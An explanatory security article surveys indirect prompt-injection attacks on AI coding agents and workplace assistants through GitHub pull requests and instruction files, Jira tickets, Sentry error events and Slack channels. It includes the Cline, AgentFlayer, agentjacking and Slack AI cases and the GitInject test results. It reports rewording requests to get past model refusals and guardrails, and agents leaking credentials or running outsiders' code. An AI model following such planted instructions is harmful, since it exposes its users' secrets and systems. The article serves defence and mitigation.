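Guan notes that GitHub withholds secrets from fork pull requests by default, so a project is exposed to the pull request attack only if it has given those pull requests access to its secrets. He says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

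Anthropic scored the flaw in its reviewer at 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale and paid Guan $100. It also told him that its action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", though the product's purpose is to read other people's pull requests. Google paid him $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue without significant risk, then reopened it when Guan supplied evidence from the agent's code, and paid him $500.

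In July 2026 the security vendor Noma published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer feature that lets teams write workflows in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue, could read other repositories in the same organisation, and could post comments. An outsider opened an issue and an automation assigned it, so no employee had to act. The agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted it in a comment on the public issue.

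Levi writes that the attacker needed no access or credentials. GitHub does require an account to file an issue, but the account needs no role in the organisation. GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent the leak, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings. He ran the attack on repositories he had set up himself, and it depended on a workflow with read access across the organisation. A workflow confined to the public repository would have had no private file to publish.

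### What happened at Cline

Only one of these disclosures overlaps with a real compromise. On 21 December 2025, Cline's team added an agent to sort incoming issues. It ran Anthropic's Claude with permission to execute commands, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found the flaw, and in *Clinejection* he explains how an issue title could lead to control over Cline's releases. The sorting workflow couldn't change Cline's code or read its publishing keys, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with a workflow that had the keys and published a new test version each night. An attacker who could run commands in the sorting workflow could replace the cached files, and the nightly workflow would then run their code.

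Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using his own key for Claude Opus 4.5. The model followed the instructions in the malicious title in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and followed up several times without getting a useful answer, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, describes a second mistake. While replacing its publishing keys, the team deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The exposed token didn't appear on the page the team used to check its work, so the page showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

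On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's public security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that this release had an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source program. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. By then developers had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a count by the security company StepSecurity, cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The release made no other changes to Cline's program and did not affect its editor extensions, which have millions of installations.

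An outsider did obtain and use a publishing token, but it is less certain that they got it by prompt injection. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed in a way that matches a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says the attacker's first step is unclear. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used an issue title but doesn't identify an issue that was used this way. Prompt injection is the most likely explanation, but people who cite the Cline incident as a proven case of it are claiming more than either Khan or Cline does.

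Rizwan writes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands. Cline removed the sorting agent and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing keys. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run.

### What the vendors have patched

Cline's flaw was in its own configuration, so Cline could remove it for everybody. A vendor that fixes a widely used agent still has to get the fix to the people who run it. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner Microsoft had neither published security advisories about Guan's findings nor assigned them CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable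 version. Without an advisory, those users had little reason to change it.

In response to Guan's report, Anthropic blocked the command his attack had used and added security advice to its documentation. Guan objects that other commands can reach the same data, and recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs instead of banning dangerous ones individually. GitHub described the exposure in Copilot as a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

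The vendors had already made more substantial fixes by the time researchers presented another set of flaws at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes critical flaws in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents, which one malicious GitHub issue could be enough to exploit, and reports mitigations from all three vendors. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*, a page from a security vendor, gives more detail:

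- In Google's Gemini CLI, a crafted settings file could run commands before the agent's sandbox, its restricted environment, had started. The flaw affects versions before 0.39.1, and versions of the matching GitHub action before 0.1.22.
- In Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent could contact certain approved websites without asking permission. The researchers turned one of those sites into an outbound channel. Versions before 2.1.163 are vulnerable.
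- OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace. The agent that read the outsider's issue wrote a file called AGENTS.md, and the next run loaded that file as authoritative instructions.

The Google and Anthropic flaws received CVE numbers, so administrators can look up whether their versions are affected. OpenAI had separated the two runs and made the workspace read-only before the conference.

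The Codex attack needed one agent to write the instruction file for another. On a pull request, an outsider can supply the file directly.

### GitInject's attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test this attack and others in real GitHub repositories. For each run, GitInject created a temporary repository, installed a vendor's workflow, submitted an issue or pull request as an outsider, and let GitHub run the agent. It then used GitHub's programming interface to check the result, such as whether a credential had appeared in a comment, and deleted the repository. For attacks meant to corrupt a code review, another model judged the review and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

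The researchers had good reason to test on GitHub itself, because existing simulators missed most of the attacks that worked there. They compared three simulators with GitHub on 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which succeeded in the live tests. One simulator detected four of the 14, and the other two detected none. The simulated runners lacked the stored credentials that the real attacks stole.

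The main study covered eleven named attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The researchers mostly used the vendors' published configurations, but they switched Google's workflow to `pull_request_target` to give it access to secrets. Of the 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

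The location of the instructions mattered most. Coding agents look for a file in the repository that explains the project's conventions, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude or AGENTS.md for Codex, and treat it as guidance from the owner. When a workflow copies an outsider's pull request onto the runner, it also copies the outsider's version of that file, so the agent reviews the contribution under instructions the outsider supplied.

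| Models tested | Attacks through pull request or issue text | Attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

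The cleanest comparison used Google's agent with three Gemini models. A request for the agent's secret key failed in all five runs with each model when it appeared in the pull request's description. The same request succeeded in all five runs with each model when it came from the instruction file, which gave it more authority.

The other instruction-file attack required no stolen key. A pull request contained a security module with a deliberate flaw, plus an instruction file that excluded that kind of flaw from the review. Claude's review reported other problems but not the flaw, which Claude found when the file was absent. A maintainer who relied on the review would have had no sign that anything was missing.

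The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted both instruction-file attacks, while both succeeded against the newest Gemini model. This is encouraging for two vendors, but two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Isbarov and colleagues also calculate that an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43 percent.

Khan's experience is another reason not to take the zeros as evidence of safety. In GitInject, three Claude models refused every time an issue's body asked for a credential. Khan's issue title, which asked for what looked like a routine installation, worked on Claude Opus 4.5 every time. The models and settings differed, so the comparison is loose, but a model that refuses an obvious attempt to steal a credential may still take a step that leads to the theft.

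An outsider can cause some damage without getting the agent to break any rule. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asked for a long answer. Claude's review cost the repository's owner $1.11, and the outsider paid nothing. They project that a hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, depending on whether the agent complied, which would be a minor loss for most companies.

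The instruction-file attacks also worked in five out of five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers ran these tests on pipelines they wrote around Claude Code, so the results don't show whether GitLab's own AI product is vulnerable. On Hugging Face, unlike on the other two sites, stealing a token through the pull request's description also worked every time. The researchers suspect, but didn't confirm, that the agent there didn't separate the description from the owner's instructions.

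They then tried defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't store the repository token with the copied files | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Delete Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
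| All three changes above | 2 | 4 |
| Let the agent only advise, not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Run only for authors on a trusted list | 0 | 4 |
| Trusted authors plus the first three changes | 0 | 3 |

Not storing the token is a one-line change that had no drawbacks in these tests, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses GitHub's standard checkout step, with or without an AI agent. Deleting Markdown files also removes legitimate documentation, and vendors keep adding other kinds of settings file that an agent may load. Stopping the agent from merging code is worth doing, but the maintainer may still receive a review that an outsider has corrupted.

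The trusted list, which relies on GitHub's author associations, stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It would not catch a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. It also denies automated review to the strangers whose contributions an open project invites and whose code most needs checking. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run keeps review available to them but takes the maintainer's time. Approval does not change the text the agent reads or the rights it has, so the maintainer has to look for malicious instructions before approving, in the source and the changed files as well as on the formatted page.

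## Who can write to a company's own bug tracker?

Many companies plan their engineering work in a private tracker, such as Jira or Linear, where only employees have accounts. People outside the company still supply some of the text, because a bug tracker records what goes wrong for users, who are mostly outsiders, and employees and software copy those users' words into it all day. An issue on a public GitHub repository carries the account name of the stranger who opened it, but the copied text may not. Because only employees have accounts, it's easy to treat the tracker as internal and let a coding agent read it with few precautions.

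### How outsiders' words get in

| Route | Who writes the text | How it reaches the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | Anyone the help desk accepts | An integration copies the ticket, or an employee links it to an issue |
| Support chat | A customer or website visitor | An employee or an agent turns the conversation into an issue |
| Email to the tracker | Anyone who has the address | The tracker turns the message into an issue |
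| Error report | Anyone who has the key in the company's web page | Monitoring software collects it, and an employee or an agent takes it up |
| Feedback form or board | A visitor, sometimes with a self-registered account | An employee creates an issue from the comment |
| App-store review | Anyone with an account at the store | An employee or a monitoring tool copies the review |
| Bug-bounty report | A security researcher, often with a self-registered account | An employee or the bounty service copies the report |

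On some of these routes, an employee reads the text before it enters the tracker. Staff normally check a bug-bounty report, for example, before passing it to developers. But they are checking whether the flaw is real, and a genuine report may well contain commands and samples of hostile input that a developer needs to reproduce the problem. An agent asked to reproduce the flaw then has a legitimate reason to run commands that a stranger wrote.

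An employee may need to do little to bring a customer's content into Linear. According to Linear's *Zendesk*, support staff can create an issue from a Zendesk ticket or link the ticket to an existing issue, and the issue then displays text quoted from the customer. In Intercom, a customer-messaging product, staff can have Linear's AI agent write the issue's title and description, which Linear says it does after reading the entire conversation, including the customer's messages and any attachments.

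In December 2025, Linear (2025) introduced a version for recorded customer calls that needs "No prompts or clicks". The agent reviews each transcript, files the product feedback it finds as issues, and sends them to the relevant team's triage queue, where new issues wait for sorting. Linear can also merge duplicate requests into existing issues automatically, so a stranger's request may be attached to an issue that an employee opened. The queue lets the team look at an issue before anyone starts work on it, but this helps little if a coding agent searches the whole tracker, including the queue.

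### From a support email to a developer's computer

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack that used this kind of route. Marina Simakov of Zenity, which researches the security of AI agents, published it on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). The target was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which a developer had connected to Jira through MCP. The outsider's text travels in four steps:

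1. An outsider emails the company's support address, and Zendesk opens a ticket under the sender's name.
2. An integration copies the ticket into Jira. Integrations usually write through an account of their own, so Jira may list the integration as the issue's author. The sender's name might survive in the text or behind a link to the ticket.
3. A developer asks Cursor to handle the issue. The Jira connector returns the outsider's words just as it would return a colleague's.
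4. Cursor follows the instructions in the issue, using the access that the developer gave it.

The outsider's name probably disappears at step 2. This is an inference from how integrations usually work, since Simakov doesn't record which author Jira displayed. The tests in the write-up start with a ticket already in Jira, and Simakov gives the support email as a realistic way for an outsider to put one there.

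In the first test, the ticket asked for secrets stored with the code. Cursor refused, citing good security practice. Simakov reworded the request, and Cursor found a login token in the repository and sent it out. Willison, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, writes that Cursor follows the instructions in such a ticket "at least some of the time", and the published evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

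The second test targeted files outside the repository. Simakov put dummy Amazon cloud credentials in another folder on the computer and turned on Cursor's protection for external files. Cursor rejected several tickets, but one eventually got it to find the credentials, because the protection didn't stop it from reading files. Cursor then prepared to send the credentials to an outside website.

Zenity Labs calls this a "0click" attack, which is true only in that the developer doesn't have to click on anything malicious; they still have to point Cursor at the ticket. The theft can finish unattended only if Cursor is also in auto-run mode, which lets it use its tools without asking for approval. Simakov says this setting is common because approving every tool call is exhausting. The write-up is inconsistent about whether auto-run was on in the second test, but it says the final step waited for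 approval.

Cursor could send the secret out in two ways, by putting it in a web request to the outsider's site or by posting it as a comment on the Jira issue. If the company copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, the comment could reach the outsider as a reply to the original email. This could happen even if Cursor never received the link between the issue and its sender, because the integration would have kept that link and used it to deliver the comment.

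Simakov reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025, and Cursor answered three days later that it was a known issue. Cursor advised users to review each MCP server, connect only those that access trusted content, and use an exclusion file to list files the agent should not read. Zenity Labs also recommends the file, but only as a best-effort control. Its disclosure timeline includes no response from Atlassian or Zendesk.

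Willison calls Cursor's main recommendation "pretty difficult" to follow, since attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. With Jira, for example, most developers would probably trust the content in their employer's private tracker, and they may not know that somebody in another department has connected it to the support inbox. Zenity Labs more usefully advises finding out where the data behind each connector comes from.

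Even a careful review of connectors could miss this attack, because the Jira connector only supplied the untrusted text, while Cursor's built-in tools read the files and made the web request. Snyk Labs, part of a security vendor, offers a free scanner that looks for the same dangerous combination as Willison's trifecta. Before August 2025 it examined only the connectors a user had installed, so it would have found nothing wrong here. Snyk then extended it to cover built-in tools.

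### Error reports that anyone can send

Outsiders can also reach developers without going through the help desk. When an app crashes on a user's device, error-monitoring software such as Sentry sends the developers a report, called an event, with details of what went wrong. In a web app, the code that sends the event runs in the visitor's browser, so the visitor can read the key it uses.

Sentry calls this key a Data Source Name, or DSN. It contains a server address, a project number and a public key, and it tells the software where to send events. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says a DSN is safe to publish because it only lets people submit events and related data, not read anything. Sentry accepts that people could use it to send events "with any information they want", but says this rarely happens. Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* also says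 that a visible key is not a vulnerability.

That position was reasonable while only people read the events, because a fake event could waste a developer's time but couldn't run anything by itself. In *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, an old thread on Sentry's forum, someone asks whether anyone could extract a key and flood a project. The reply concedes that nothing can automatically prevent this, but says Sentry hasn't heard of it causing a practical problem. When an agent reads the events, an outsider needs only permission to write them for indirect prompt injection.

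A Sentry event can carry text in many fields. Besides the error's type and message, Sentry's *Event Data* describes breadcrumbs, which normally record what happened before the error, and extra data and custom contexts that developers can define. It also describes tags, which are searchable labels, and fields for the software's version and the affected user. Sentry builds the user's identity from the event's own fields, so the sender chooses whom to name, and nobody may have checked that this person was involved.

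Sentry has several ways to reject events, most of which Sentry's *Inbound Filters* describes:

| Control | What it does | Limit as a defence against planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed domains | Rejects events from websites that aren't on the company's list | Checks only requests that name a website in their headers, and accepts all others |
| IP address filter | Drops events from chosen network addresses | The company has to know which addresses to block |
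| Error-message filter | Drops errors that match a pattern | Somebody has to anticipate the text |
| Crawler, old-browser and extension filters | Drop common sources of useless errors | They target accidental noise |
| Rate limit | Restricts the number of events | One event may be enough |
| Replacing the key | Lets the company revoke an exposed key | The new key goes into the public page too |

Sentry's allowed-domains list, the setting that looks most like a check on the writer, accepts every domain by default, according to *How do I filter out errors caused by users scraping my site*. Even a completed list can't establish who sent an event, because Sentry always accepts requests that lack the headers it checks, as requests from servers often do. Sentry suggests restricting server traffic with a rate limit or a list of approved network addresses. A company can list the addresses of its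 own servers, but not those of everyone who might visit its website.

A company can keep browser and server events apart by using a separate Sentry project for each, with its own key, as Sentry recommends. If the server key never appears in public code, a stranger can't use it to submit events directly, and an agent confined to the server project would be safer. The agent could still read text written by outsiders, because a server error may include whatever a customer had typed into the form that failed.

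Some apps also ask visitors to describe a problem. Sentry's crash-report form uses the public key and asks for a name, an email address and a description of what happened. Feedback sent through Sentry's API requires only a message. According to Sentry, an employee can then turn the comment into a Jira or GitHub issue from the feedback page.

Sentry's automatic spam detector for this feedback was built on Google's PaLM 2, a model several generations old. It is meant to move gibberish and unhelpful messages to a separate folder, so it may miss a malicious message that reads like a detailed bug report.

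### What coding agents did with planted errors

*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published by the security vendor Tenet in June 2026, describes how an outsider can use these public keys to send a fake error to a company's Sentry project. The error contains text that looks like Sentry's own advice on how to fix it. When a developer later asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the fake one through Sentry's MCP connector, follows the advice and runs the outsider's code with the developer's privileges. That code could reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

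The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with a success rate of 85 percent. Press reports differ on how it was tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* says the researchers confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets, while The Next Web's *Agentjacking* says the 85 percent came from controlled tests. Tenet Security reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors in "controlled testing", and that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. If that is right, the evidence goes beyond Simakov's tests on a single set-up. The 85 percent is still a vendor's own figure, and it may not hold for other agents or other wordings.

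Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, which according to Infosecurity Magazine had valid keys that could be used to plant events. The high number isn't surprising, since Sentry tells customers that publishing the key is safe. The count doesn't show how many of them let an agent read their errors, and only those could suffer this attack.

Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack. The planted text sounded like guidance from a tool the developer had chosen to connect, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models often infer a text's role from how it sounds. Ordinary security software also missed the attack. According to The Next Web, no step was unauthorised, because the public key allowed the outsider to submit an event and the developer had allowed the agent to run commands.

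Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and declined to fix the underlying cause. It added a filter for one particular piece of text, which The Next Web criticises as treating the symptom. Tenet argues that the attack can only be stopped when the agent decides to act. Tenet sells security for autonomous agents, so this conclusion suits its business, but David C gives similar advice to limit what a confused model can do.

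Sentry is right that it can't reliably tell a fake crash from a real one when both arrive with the same public key. But Sentry also supplies the connector, which could keep event text clearly separate from Sentry's own advice and label the event as possibly submitted by an unknown person. A model might still follow the text despite the label, but ordinary software could check the label before letting the agent run a command.

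The connector's documentation doesn't mention such a label. Sentry lists tools for reading issues, searching errors, managing projects and creating new keys. An agent can also use the connector to start Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, which investigates errors and proposes fixes. A second agent may then read the same planted event. Developers who run the connector on their own computers have to give it a token that can change projects, teams and events, so an agent that only needs to read errors would have more access than it needs.

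### How a text loses its author

Apart from error events, most text in a tracker had a reliable author at some point. Suppose a customer of the invented furniture shop writes to support that the checkout page rejects her card, and her message includes instructions for an AI agent. The help desk has her email address, but what a developer's agent learns about her depends on how the complaint gets into the tracker.

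If an integration copies a customer's ticket into the bug tracker, the integration's account may be listed as the author, as happened with the Discord bot that filed players' requests. That account belongs to the company and has permission to create issues, so a rule that treats text from internal accounts as trusted would also cover the customer's message.

An employee might instead paste the complaint into a new issue and add a line asking someone to look into it. The tracker then shows the employee as the author of both. A colleague can usually tell where the quotation begins, if only from the tone, but an agent may receive a single block of text under the employee's name. This is worse than a missing name, because it gives the agent evidence that a trusted person wrote any instructions in the complaint.

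When an agent summarizes a customer conversation in an issue, the description is in the agent's words, so there may no longer be even a change of tone to show what came from the customer. The summary may omit malicious instructions, but nobody can rely on that. It may instead restate them as a recommendation in the company's usual style, and a developer who sees only the issue can't tell which happened.

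Linear keeps more information about where an issue came from than a simple copy would. When staff link an Intercom conversation to an issue, Linear creates a customer request using the contact and company details from the conversation. Linear says that issues created from Intercom, Zendesk and some other tools also get a request that links back to the source, so an employee can read the original message. But the customer's name is attached to the request, which is separate from an AI-written description, so an agent that fetches only the description could miss its connection to the customer. The contact details are also only as reliable as the check that the support tool made.

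Jira, too, has a field for the person who reported an issue. A connector may not pass on such fields, and their contents depend on how the company set up its integrations. An administrator can check what the agent receives by sending a harmless message through a public route and fetching the resulting issue through the agent's connector. If nothing in the result identifies the sender as an outsider, telling the agent to distrust outsiders won't help much, because it can't tell which text is theirs.

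Open trackers avoid some of this confusion. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, runs a public tracker on the open-source program Bugzilla, where people can register an account and file bugs. Their account names stay on their reports and comments. The accounts are self-registered, and an agent that reads the reports can still follow malicious instructions in them. But a company could write a rule for Bugzilla that reduces an agent's permissions whenever it reads a report from an account outside the team. In a private Jira project, the same rule could miss an outsider's report because it may appear under a colleague's name.

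## Who can write to a shared chat channel?

Messages in a company's chat channels often come from non-employees. Contractors, clients, partner companies, software and people sending email can all post in these channels. Chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams usually show who posted each message, whereas in a private bug tracker an outsider's words can end up under a colleague's name. An assistant that searches chat channels can pick up text from any of these posters, even in a channel the employee asking the question has never opened.

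A company's area in Slack is called a workspace and is divided into channels. Any member of the workspace can join a public channel, though people elsewhere on the internet can't. A private channel is open only to people who have been added to it.

### Who can post, and who decides

| Who can write | Slack's default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Can join any public channel and post there | Owners and admins, and also members unless owners restrict this |
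| Single-channel guest | Can post in one channel, which an admin picks | Owners and admins |
| Multi-channel guest | Can post in the channels an admin picks | Owners and admins; members can add these guests to private channels |
| Person at another company | Can post after accepting an invitation to a shared channel | Owners, who decide which members may send invitations |
| App or bot | Any member can install an app without approval | Owners, who can require approval |
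| Holder of an incoming-webhook address | Can post to one channel | Admins, who can restrict this way of posting |
| Sender to a channel's email address | Anyone who has the address can post (paid plans only) | Owners and admins, who can limit who creates addresses |

People invited to a Slack workspace can post in a channel before they accept the invitation. According to *Explore Workspace-Level Non-Administrative Account Types*, a training page from Slack's parent company, Salesforce, members can mention an invited person in a channel. Slack then emails that person, and their reply appears in the channel.

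Companies on Slack's Business+ and Enterprise plans can make any channel read-only for most people. On the Free and Pro plans, companies can do this only for #general, the company-wide channel, according to Slack's *Manage channel posting permissions*. By default, ordinary members can change these settings, according to Slack's *Manage who can set channel posting permissions*.

Slack offers guest accounts for people such as contractors, interns and clients. An owner or admin can set an expiry date for the account or let the guest stay indefinitely. Slack shows a square or a triangle beside a guest's name, but an agent that receives only text may miss this mark, just as it may miss Zendesk's warning icon.

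Slack Connect lets people from several companies use one channel from their own workspaces. By default, an organisation's owners or admins must approve a new shared channel, according to Salesforce, but they don't necessarily choose everyone who will write in it. One type of invitation lets external people post, and another also lets them invite others. By default, everyone except guests can also exchange direct messages with someone at another company once one side has accepted an invitation.

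Apps have their own permissions. Stanford's *Safeguard Your Workplace Collaboration in Slack* warns the university's workspace owners that members can install apps without approval by default. Kemple, who works on developer relations at Slack, recommends in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* that administrators require approval for every new app. Kemple also suggests always allowing apps to post messages but reviewing any request to read a channel's history. This makes sense for protecting secrets, since an app that can only post can't read anything. But as with Sentry's public keys, permission to write is riskier when an agent reads what is written.

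An incoming webhook is a web address that software uses to post messages to a channel. Slack's guide *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* tells developers to keep this address secret because it contains the credential. A stranger who finds the address can post without an account. The message appears under the name and icon of the company's own app, and the sender can't change either. Slack searches for leaked addresses and revokes them, but a message may arrive first.

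### Email into a channel

On paid plans, Slack can give a channel or direct-message conversation its own email address, and anyone who has the address can send text there. In a channel shared between companies, each company can create an address, and everyone in the channel sees what arrives. An address created by one company therefore also exposes its partners' staff, and any assistants they use to read the channel, to text from anyone who has that address.

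By default, every member except guests can create these addresses. Slack's *Manage incoming emails for your workspace or organisation* describes the controls available to owners and admins:

- On any paid plan, they can limit who may create addresses.
- On the Business+ and Enterprise plans, they can turn incoming email off or accept it only from listed domains.
- On Enterprise plans, they can stop members from creating new addresses, but the existing ones keep working until someone deletes them.

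The last control, turning off the creation of addresses, could mislead an administrator into thinking the route is closed. The domain list is more useful. The University of Michigan's Slack help page, for example, says that channels accept email only from four university domains. But the list wouldn't stop a thief using a real university mailbox.

Microsoft Teams channels can have email addresses too, but sources differ on whether the feature is on by default. Microsoft says an IT administrator has to turn it on. *Email Integration Allows Channels to Receive Email*, an older article on Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, describes it as on by default and open to every domain. The same site's *How Secure is Sending Emails to Microsoft Teams Channels?* reports that a first test from an external address "worked straight away". Microsoft may have changed the default since then,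 or it may vary between organisations, so checking each channel is safest.

According to Microsoft, a channel can be set to accept email only from the team's members or from chosen domains, and its email address can be removed. Team owners can't override a list of domains set by the company.

### Messages that contain somebody else's words

The account that posted a message doesn't always show an agent who wrote it. For example, the sample message in Slack's guide to webhooks is a hotel guest's one-star review, which the hotel's app posts to a channel.

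Support messages can reach a shared channel in the same way. Slack describes a feature for managing customer cases that shows emails sent to a company's support address in a Slack channel. The company publishes that address for strangers to use, so anyone who can email support can also write to the channel. Employees and bots can then pass the text on again by turning chat messages into tickets, as the Discord game bot did with its players' requests.

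Uploaded files also bring outside text into a channel. An employee who uploads a supplier's PDF also uploads any hidden text in it. Slack says its AI search answers draw on most types of uploaded file. The channel shows that a trusted employee shared the file, but the supplier, or someone who tampered with the file, wrote the text the assistant reads.

Link previews are a smaller source of untrusted text. Many chat services visit a link as soon as someone posts it and display a title or summary from the page, so whoever controls the page writes text that appears in the channel. Whether that text reaches an assistant depends on the product and on what its connector includes with each message.

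### Posting where the assistant searches

Someone who wants to deceive a colleague through chat has to post where the colleague will look, but they can reach the colleague's assistant by posting anywhere it searches, which usually includes many more places.

Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains that AI apps can use the interface to search public channels that the person asking the question hasn't joined, as long as that person belongs to the workspace. Stanford tells its staff and students that Slack AI uses all public channels in their workspaces, "even those you haven't joined". Slack advertises that Slackbot, its current assistant, has access to all of a workspace's public information.

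In ITPro's *The AI-enabled Slackbot is now generally available*, Slack's chief marketing officer says of the company's hundreds of public channels, "I'm not reading those channels most days, but Slackbot is." He means this as praise, and the feature is useful because answers are often in channels that the person asking has never heard of. But because Slackbot also reads channels that employees haven't joined, they can't protect themselves by being careful about which ones they join.

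A channel with no readers may still be a good place to plant text for an assistant. On plans with Slack's AI search, an employee's question in ordinary language can bring up messages on the same subject that don't contain its exact words.

### The Slack AI attack of August 2024

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack of this kind on Slack AI, the assistant Slack offered in 2024. Slack patched the flaw that August, so the case does not show how the current product would respond.

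PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who was a member of the victim's workspace but had no access to the victim's private channels. The victim had saved an API key (a credential software uses to log in to a service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted an instruction there.

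When the victim later asked Slack AI for the key, its search found both the victim's private note and the attacker's message and put them in the model's context window. The model followed the attacker's instruction and gave the victim a link whose address contained the key. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server. The attacker had never seen the private channel and didn't need to know the key.

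The private note, the attacker's message and the link completed Willison's trifecta. The attacker still depended on the victim to ask about the key and then click the link. The victim had little reason to distrust the link, since the company's own assistant had provided it in answer to the victim's question.

The victim would also have struggled to work out what happened. Slack AI listed sources under its answers, but here it cited only the victim's own note, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, someone asked for a summary of a manager's messages and got a phishing link, but this time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, which made them an unreliable way to trace an attack.

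PromptArmor told Slack about the problem on 14 August and sent videos and screenshots the next day. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It pointed out that all members can search even public channels they have not joined, and called this "intended behavior."

Slack was right that the victim was allowed to read the attacker's message, but its answer did not address the flaw, which was that the message could determine what Slack AI did with the victim's private note. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

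PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said the next day that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances", including an existing account in the workspace, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Needing an account is a serious obstacle for an attacker in a firm of ten people, but less of one in a company with thousands of members, any of whom could be careless with a password or hold a grudge. Outsiders have also found ways to get accounts, as De Ceukelaire did with Ticket Trick.

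PromptArmor argued that an attacker might soon not need an account. Slack AI began using uploaded files in its answers on the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, so an employee could bring in the attacker's instruction by uploading a document from outside. PromptArmor had finished testing before this change and described the file attack as highly likely, but had not demonstrated it. SC Media, a security news site, asked Slack's owner Salesforce about the file attack and got no reply.

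### A connector that leaked through link previews

The planted text in the Slack AI attack came from chat, but in a 2025 case it came from elsewhere and chat was the outbound channel. The flaw was in a Slack connector that Anthropic had published as an example when it introduced MCP. *Security Advisory*, from the AI security blog Embrace The Red, describes two demonstrations.

In one demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to analyse a source file that contained hidden instructions. In the other, a user asked Claude's desktop app to summarise a document for colleagues on Slack. Each time, the agent posted a message with private data in a link. Slack then visited the link to prepare a preview, which sent the data to an outside server. Unlike the attack on Slack AI, neither demonstration required anyone to click the link.

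The attack would have worked even if the agent could post to only one private channel, because a preview sends a request outside the company regardless of who is in the channel. An administrator might well consider such a channel safe enough for the agent to post without approval, since only colleagues can read it. Embrace The Red recommends turning previews off for everything an agent posts, which takes two extra lines of code in the connector.

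Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the connector, possibly for unrelated reasons, and did not plan to fix the flaw. The connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week when the advisory came out. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, but some companies were probably running the unmaintained connector.

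### What Slack's connector and assistant do now

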